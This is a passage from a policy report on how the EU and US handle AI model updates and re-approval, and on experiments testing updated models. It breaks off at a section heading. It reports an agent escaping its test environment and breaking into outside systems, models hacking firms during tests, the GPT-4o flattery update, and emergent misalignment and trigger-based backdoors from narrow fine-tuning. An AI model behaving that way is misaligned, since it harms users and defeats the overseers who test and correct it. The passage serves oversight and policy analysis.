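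The Act applies this test to one system at a time, so it can miss effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program to estimate each patient's surgical risk. The program's provider recalibrates it under a plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A second program uses the risk score to set alarm thresholds for patients recovering on the ward. Its alarms may become less reliable because its provider validated it with the old scores. Yet nobody has changed the second program, and no provider has made a substantial modification.

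The definition of substantial modification refers to the initial assessment, not the previous version, so it partly covers cumulative drift. Ten small retrainings that together take the software outside its plan would count as a substantial modification. But providers don't have to assess the combined effect of small updates on a fixed date. CERRE suggests periodically reassessing a series of small updates, but warns that this would add to the cost of compliance.

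### Who is responsible for a changed system

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. If the retailer adds the attendance records itself, it must carry out the new assessment. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

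Suppose a benefits office sets up Wren, the invented chatbot, to decide who is eligible for housing support. That is a high-risk use, so the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. The maker then changes Wren eight times in September. The office would have to judge whether each change was a substantial modification, and it might not know about several of them.

The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which gives makers of general chatbots a strong incentive to say so in their terms. A separate rule requires the supplier of a model to agree in writing on the help that a high-risk provider needs, and CERRE finds it unclear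 whether that duty still applies after such a statement.

Responsibility can also shift without anyone deciding it should. An employer may license a chatbot for general office work, and its recruiters may then start using it to compare candidates. CERRE asks whether this would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. If the threshold for becoming a provider is low, many ordinary employers would have to carry out conformity assessments.

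### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could still sell unassessed copies years later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

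A recital in the original Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system has no initial assessment to compare a change with and no list of planned changes. The exemption for older systems also gives vendors a reason not to change them, because a major repair to biased rankings could end the exemption. Vendors that replace the underlying model every few months will probably lose the exemption soon.

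### Changes too small for a new assessment

Many updates change a system's answers without requiring a new assessment. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) study how this affects users. Update opacity occurs when even an expert user cannot explain why an update changed the system's output for the same input. A doctor may have learned over several months when to trust a diagnostic program, and an update can make that experience misleading. Their table matches seven kinds of change to the Act.

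| Kind of change | Example | Does it need a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Making a decision instead of supporting one | Yes |
| Unplanned change that affects compliance | Materially different accuracy | Yes |
| Change fixed in advance | Periodic retraining within set limits | No, if the provider assessed and documented it |
| Software versions | New operating system or code library | If it affects compliance; the provider must record it |
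| Data | New source; different labelling | If it affects compliance |
| Risk controls after release | New alert threshold | Not by itself; the provider must document it |
| Human oversight, interface and instructions | New way to override the system | If unplanned and it affects compliance |

Several rows depend on whether the change affects compliance, which is the question that the Commission has not yet explained.

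Ferrario and Hatherley propose rules for telling users about changes that do not require a new assessment. Before release, the provider would choose measures such as accuracy and the effectiveness of human oversight. A function *L* would then assign the list of measurements at time *t*, *m*(*t*), to one of several levels, *T*(*t*) = *L*(*m*(*t*)). In their example, the only measure is accuracy, and the top level starts at 0.9. If accuracy fell below that, the provider would have to act, for example by reassessing the system. A fall from 0.97 to 0.91 would not change the level but could still trigger a notice to users, with different thresholds for different groups of users.

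They prefer distinct steps to a smooth curve because small fluctuations on a curve might keep changing the assessed level. Steps have the same problem at their boundaries. A system whose accuracy moved between 0.899 and 0.901 would keep changing level, so a practical rule would need a margin around each boundary.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, needs no approval before release. Its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can order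 a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

These duties continue as long as the model is in use. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes any later development by the same provider, while a new main training run would produce a new model. Wren's maker was therefore still working on the same model when it fine-tuned the chatbot to sound warmer, and had to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

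A different company that modifies the model can become a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. Few companies that fine-tune models come close to that. The test is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor guide to danger, because fine-tuning that uses little of it can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

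The rule closest to a re-approval trigger for chatbots is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, a company that signs must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a safety report for each of its models with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report.

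The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. Examples in the Code include further training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model answers, and a serious incident. Before releasing such a change itself, the company must finish the risk assessment and the updated report. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

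If Wren's model had systemic risk and its maker had signed the Code, giving Wren access to email would probably have required an updated report before release. Loosening the biology filter would probably have required one too, if the maker had relied on the filter to justify the original risk. The new model of 30 September would have needed its own report. Compressing the weights probably would not have required an update. The warmer tone might have, depending on whether the maker thought it had materially changed the model's behaviour.

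Much therefore depends on who in the company makes that judgement. The Code requires each company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this measure as the part of the commitment on risk responsibility that most needs clarification, and provides a checklist. A company could then have its assurance staff check decisions not to update a report, so that the team releasing the new version would not make the final decision.

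Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the Act. For those that sign, the six-monthly update gives some protection against cumulative drift, because the company must look again at the model even if it judged each individual change immaterial.

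## US frontier AI in 2026: staged release and the bills to license it

The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to judge when a model has changed enough to need a new safety report. The United States has no federal law that goes even that far, and no statute requires a company to get approval for an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the federal government controlled when two leading companies could release new models. Members of Congress have since proposed giving such decisions a legal basis, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

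### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models before release. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, officials must develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyberattacks and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. General release follows the partner stage, which has no fixed length.

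An earlier draft, from May, allowed the government up to 90 days. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But both the draft and the final order provide that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order also covers only the danger from hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make a biological weapon would not count as a covered model. Because the benchmark is classified, the public cannot check whether officials apply it consistently to every company.

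### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June an export-control letter from the government halted the release, and the model did not return until 1 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controls also covered a second Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and that the standoff affected AI politics around the world.

Export controls are an unusual way to stop a product launch. The US Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to export a particular technology, and giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country can also count as an export. A public chatbot has users in many countries, and its maker rarely knows their nationality, so a control on exports can also restrict the chatbot's release.

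On 26 June OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 partners that the government had approved. The government cleared the model for wider release on 8 July.

The GPT-5.6 episode looks much like investigational authorisation for a drug, because officials limited who could use the product before deciding on general release. The Fable 5 episode looks more like a clinical hold, or California's suspension of Cruise, because the government stopped a product already in use. Anthropic had not applied for permission and was not legally required to.

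In both cases the executive branch set the conditions. OpenAI's participation was legally voluntary, but the company had a strong reason to cooperate because the government had just stopped a rival's model by letter. Unlike a drug company that disagrees with the FDA, OpenAI and Anthropic could not point to a statute that lists what the government may ask for.

The evidence is harder to assess because the government made these decisions before the benchmark and framework that the order called for were ready. On 1 July the White House was still in "advanced talks" with developers about standards, and it shared a draft framework with them only later that month, according to press reports that Lau and colleagues collected. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was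 "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the June episodes were the start of a regular practice.

Anthropic's right of appeal was weak. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review agency actions. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. Waymo, by contrast, could demand a hearing within 21 days when California barred its cars from freeways. OpenAI had even less to appeal than Anthropic, because it had agreed to the process and had no formal refusal to challenge.

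The informal approach was fast. The government imposed controls on Fable 5 three days after its release and lifted them 19 days later, and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days with partners. Few statutory procedures would impose or lift restrictions that quickly. But an FDA authorisation identifies the product it covers and lists what the company must still do, whereas every step in the June order comes before release. Anthropic has loosened Fable 5's biology filters since its release, and the order has no rule on whether the government should review such a change.

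### The voluntary arrangements up to December

Two security failures in July increased the pressure for firmer rules. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two models it used was an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A review before release could not have prevented either failure, since both happened during testing.

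The administration considered creating an independent watchdog for frontier models, similar to the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. In September it chose a voluntary agreement instead, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia and with Elon Musk of xAI. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

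In early December the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the Accord is voluntary, no statute penalises a company that misses the deadline, but the government showed in June that it can apply pressure in other ways.

Supporters of a statute point to competition. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October that voluntary limits are hard to sustain because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its rivals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, supports the Accord but has warned that a single company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public.

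*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that requires approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". On that account, the United States already has a form of pre-release approval in practice, although the administration's order, under which it runs, expressly does not authorise one.

### State laws leave the trigger to the company

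California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, an overview by the lawyer Tam. All three laws deal mainly with published safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and none is a licensing law.

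The disclosure rules in California's SB 53 are the closest the law comes to a re-approval trigger. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to describe in its published framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

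*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that New York's law has the same clause. In both states the company therefore writes the test, applies it and judges the result. Illinois's auditors may be able to catch a company that breaks its own framework, but a compliance audit would probably not assess whether the framework set a sensible test.

The public can read the criteria, which is one clear merit of the approach. A company that promised to report only the most dramatic changes would have to say so on its website, where journalists and rivals could compare its criteria with those of other companies. EU providers can keep their equivalent plans in technical documentation that outsiders may not see.

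### How small changes avoid the trigger

Kwon and Casper examined how SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a 2025 federal bill would treat AI systems that a company uses only internally. They found that all of them assess a system at particular moments, while internal systems can change continuously. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system may have very different abilities. If the company's criteria treated each change as immaterial, none of the changes would have required a disclosure.

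For example, Wren's maker could set its threshold at a five-point rise over the previous version on a hacking test. If the score rose two points a week, no version would meet the threshold, even though the score would be 26 points higher after 13 weeks. A state could prevent this by requiring companies to measure from the last version they reported on, much as the FDA does for devices.

The laws offer some protection against gradual change. Both states require large developers to send officials a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to review their frameworks every year. In the example, the summary would arrive after the 13 weeks. But it would not include the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check it. The duty to assess internal use before it begins also applies only if a company uses a model "extensively", a word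 that neither law defines.

Kwon and Casper's conclusion comes from reading legal texts, and no enforcement case has tested it. It is strongest for internal systems, because users, researchers and journalists can notice when a company changes a public chatbot, but people outside the company don't see changes to a model that only employees use. This seems to matter because one of the OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 incidents was an internal prototype.

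Drug law applies from the first trial in people, long before any sale. The 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have required developers to give the government code and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying without cooperating would have applied only to systems released outside the company. A developer that kept a dangerous model to itself would have faced little practical enforcement.

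### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill has the most detailed public text of the main federal proposals. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

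The July text no longer lets the company define a substantial modification. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set the criteria. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the term as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights or adding a feature.

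That definition is close to circular, because a change needs an assessment if it is the kind of change that needs one, and the Under Secretary would have to decide which changes qualify. It also concerns how a company deploys a model, whereas the most worrying changes may be to the model itself. A company could argue that retraining a model without adding features leaves its deployment unchanged. Yet the bill uses the same phrase for changes made by training when it explains how to count computing power.

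For Wren, access to users' email would probably count as a substantial modification, because it is a new feature. Loosening the biology filter might count, and it is doubtful whether the warmer tone would. The new model of 30 September would need a report anyway. So Wren's maker would publish two to four reports for the eight changes it made that month.

Publishing a report would not delay a release, because the company could do both on the same day. The July bill relies on outside assessors instead of approval. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation to report on its safety practices at least every six months. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which resembles the balance the FDA strikes for an emergency use authorisation. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic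 risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a provisional order that expires after 45 days, followed if necessary by a 90-day final order that the Secretary can renew only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Anthropic had no such process in June. Under the July bill, the 19-day halt to Fable 5 would have fitted within one provisional order, but the Secretary would have had to state the risk and what Anthropic could do to end the halt.

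Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, the restriction on a model lapses and the model returns, whereas the EU's conditional authorisation for medicines lapses unless the EMA renews it. This protects companies from restrictions that officials impose and then forget, but an understaffed department could lose control of a dangerous model by missing a deadline.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill that would let stronger state laws stand, whereas the July text would have barred states from imposing new duties in the same areas. The full text had not been released by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement, and Obernolte has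 not signed on to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Approval before release: the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of approval regulation among the three main bills. A developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, based on tests by independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. Unlike Makena's owners, who profited from delay, a developer would lose money from it and so would have good reason to deliver its evidence quickly.

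The incentive would weaken after the first approval. A company already selling an approved model would prefer to describe its next version as an update to it, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. MONITOR's reach would therefore depend on its rule for changed models.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November. According to their announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". States could set stronger rules.

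A discussion draft followed that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff could use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Compared with a rule that begins at the point of sale, this better covers the gap that Kwon and Casper describe. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in research. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills, but they criticise its timetable, under which the emergency powers would start almost at once and most other duties only after 18 months.

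MONITOR would use private assessors to run its reviews, while SAFE would use government ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June think tank paper on a different proposal to require assessment before release, argues that such a requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. It adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

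Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would provide for a 30-day review plus another 30 days. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, but it has no approval stage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that came just before it.

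Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and to get approval for high-risk systems before release (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). A charter covers the company rather than a particular version of a model, so it stays valid when the model is updated. But ten years is a very long time between reviews of a company that may replace its main product several times a year.

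### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's waiting period

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

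Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The events of June support him, since the government stopped Fable 5 within three days using a general power over exports, and nobody had to show that 50 people were in imminent danger. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in narrower powers, because the government had stopped its model. Yet part of the criticism also applies to the July version of the FRONTIER Act. It used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, though for a longer list of dangers, and its emergency procedure would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

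Amodei went much further on 30 November. His outline would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and employee-like access for evaluators. The government could block the training or deployment of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

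Unlike the review in the June order, that wait would restrict a developer's own use of its model for AI research, even if the public could already use the model. It is meant to give people time to find problems before a flawed model influences the next one. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, starting when it finishes training a frontier model. A company that waits alone loses research time while its rivals continue, which may explain why the voluntary period is much shorter than the one Anthropic's head wants in law.

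The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Stages | Conditions | What sends a changed model back | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Government access, then trusted partners, then general release | Voluntary; classified tests of cyber ability | No rule; every step comes before release | Up to 30 days before partners get access |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No approval; a public report at release | Published safety framework; incident reports | The company's own criteria, which require a new report | Report due by the day of release |
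| FRONTIER Act, July text | No approval; emergency suspension | Yearly audit; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Criteria set by the regulator, which require a new report | Suspension for 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Tests by independent organisations | Hashim and colleagues mention no rule | Hashim and colleagues mention no limit |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Tests before internal use or release; power to block | Federal standards; evaluators inside companies | Hashim and colleagues mention no rule | Most duties start after 18 months |
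| Anthropic's draft | No approval; power to block for imminent risk | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Periodic evaluation of the company and its models | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Amodei's outline | Assessment before training and internal use; tests; a wait | Evaluators with employee-like access | Greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build others |

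The bills differ much more on who does the testing than on what should happen after a model changes. Only the state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a trigger for action after a change, and under both, a changed model leads to a new report rather than a new approval decision. The table's re-approval column has the most gaps, although a chatbot is updated after release for far longer than it waits to be released.

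None of the federal measures is close to becoming law. Any bill that does not pass by early January lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted rules that might hold the industry back.

### A 60-day review against a release every seven weeks

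OpenAI's recent releases show how a fixed review period would fit the pace of new models. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the government cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July 2026. The version number rose four steps in those 209 days, or about one step every 52 days. The gaps varied, and GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1.

A 60-day review would last about eight days longer than the average 52-day gap between OpenAI's releases. If OpenAI could have several models under review at once, each would reach the public 60 days late, and the next would usually be ready before the last came out. The average number of reviews open at once is the length of a review divided by the gap between releases, which for OpenAI is 60 ÷ 52, or about 1.15. The last column of the table assumes five developers that all release models at OpenAI's pace.

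| Length of review | Open reviews, one developer | Open reviews, five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 8.6 |

A government team could probably handle six reviews at a time if it had enough specialists. A company would face a stricter limit if it had to wait for one decision before filing again. At its recent pace it would release seven models a year, but it could get only six through 60-day reviews, or four through 90-day reviews. It might skip a version or put more changes into each one, which would make every review harder.

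Which changes trigger a review matters more than how long the review takes. If each of Wren's eight changes in September had needed a 60-day review, and its maker had kept up that rate, the regulator would have had about 16 reviews open for Wren alone. If only the email access, the warmer tone and the new model had triggered reviews, it would have had six.

Companies could shorten the delay by submitting a model before finishing it. The government would then test an earlier version than the one the public received, so it would need a rule for how much the company could change the model during the review. The re-approval problem would therefore arise even before the first approval.

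The harm from waiting also depends on what is in the new model. Drug companies can strengthen a warning immediately because the warning is separate from the drug. An AI company may correct a dangerous behavior in the same training run that makes the model better at hacking, and users would wait 60 days for the correction. The company could add a filter to the old model in the meantime, if the rules let it tighten safeguards without review.

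At 52 days between models, Amodei's 60-day wait would stop each model from helping with the next one unless the company slowed down. Slowing development is part of his purpose. Anthropic's 14-day wait would leave about 38 days for each model to help with the next. At one model every 52 days, OpenAI would release about ten more models during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

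## What experiments show about testing updated models

A review before release tests one version of a model, and the next version may follow within weeks. The review is much more useful if its results also hold for that next version. In 2025, an OpenAI update went badly despite good test results. Researchers have since measured how well results carry over from one version to the next and designed statistical tests for deciding whether to release an update.

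### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The company expected a subtle change and did not announce it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

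The update had generally done well in OpenAI's tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users trying to cause harm, so they did not cover flattery.

Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But no launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should avoid it. OpenAI gave more weight to its good test results than to the testers' unease and released the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was "concerning"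 to see OpenAI deploy a model so clearly at odds with its own goals.

The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty version for three or four days.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A regulator that reviewed the changes separately would probably have cleared them all, and one that relied on the company's tests would probably have cleared the combined update too. Wren, the invented chatbot, underwent the same kind of change when its tone became warmer on 19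 September.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Narrow training can change behaviour everywhere

One experiment gives regulators a strong reason not to repeat only the tests that relate to an update, such as coding tests after new training in coding. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the code had security holes that the replies did not mention. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, and the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time.

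The retrained model also gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with what people want from an assistant) to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. The same effect appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba.

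The team's first paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which gave the effect its name, reports two further experiments. In one, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the retrained model did not become misaligned. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In the other, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

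Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment spreads so widely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies across questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong afterwards. If that result holds up, a developer could use it to decide which tests to run first. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful fine-tuning with a harmless one. It cites earlier work in which training on insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy breaches, while training on bad advice led to harmful recommendations. Two updates with the same overall score could therefore need different remedies.

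These experiments used deliberately sabotaged training data, and a company would not knowingly put thousands of such examples in an ordinary update. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how often normal updates go wrong. But the experiments show that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to which tests to repeat. Such a change would also fall below the European Commission's one-third threshold for computing power, since training on 6,000 examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing power GPT-4o needed.

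### Retraining by the same recipe

A company can also change a model unintentionally by repeating its own training procedure. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define a recipe as everything except chance that determines the result: the starting model, the data, the settings and the software. They combined nine language models with four amounts of training data to make 36 recipes, and ran each one 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. The task was to spot made-up answers to questions. They scored each run by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on real and on made-up answers. Guessing scores 50%, and they counted any run below 70% as a failure.

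One recipe usually produced a score of about 97%, but 12 of its 59 runs scored below 70%, several of them close to chance. Its average was 88%, but almost no single run had that score. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the threshold, 15 failed in more than a tenth of their runs.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. If a recipe fails 10% of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 59% for five runs and just under 10% for 22. A company therefore needs 22 runs without a failure to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. To show a rate below 1% with 99% confidence, it needs 459 runs without a failure. Only nine of the 36 recipes met the 10% standard after 59 runs.

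A training procedure that works on one kind of data can also fail on another. One procedure never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogues, it failed in 20 of 29 runs. A plan that lets a company retrain on each year's data in effect authorises a procedure before anyone knows how it will behave on that data, which is why a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) also sets pass marks for each updated model.

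The models in this study were small by current standards, and some collapse during training in a way that a large chatbot may not. The method would also be hard to apply to frontier models. Fifty-nine runs took under seven minutes for the smallest model and 2.6 hours for the largest, but training a frontier model 59 times would be too expensive, so its developer can realistically test only the versions it produces. Developers of smaller models rarely report repeated runs either. Among 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the descriptions of only three included results from more than one run, and none included how often training failed.

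### Whether a different model is a worse one

A lower score does not always mean that a model has lost an ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, and first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, and the study counted such code as failing to run. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but not necessarily its abilities. The formatting change was still a problem for programmers whose software expected plain code.

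Replacing the model inside an AI system can sometimes make the system much less reliable. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI system for testing scientific hypotheses that was meant to accept false claims at most 10% of the time. When its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5, its estimated error rate rose from 8.2% to 78%.

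An average can also stay level while individual answers get worse. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) measured the share of "negative flips", test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and found them widespread when developers updated language models. Fibresolve's second version was more accurate overall but had two negative flips among its 300 patients. A regulator has to decide whether those two flips matter, since a rule that allowed none would block nearly every improvement.

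### Failing to find harm is weak evidence of safety

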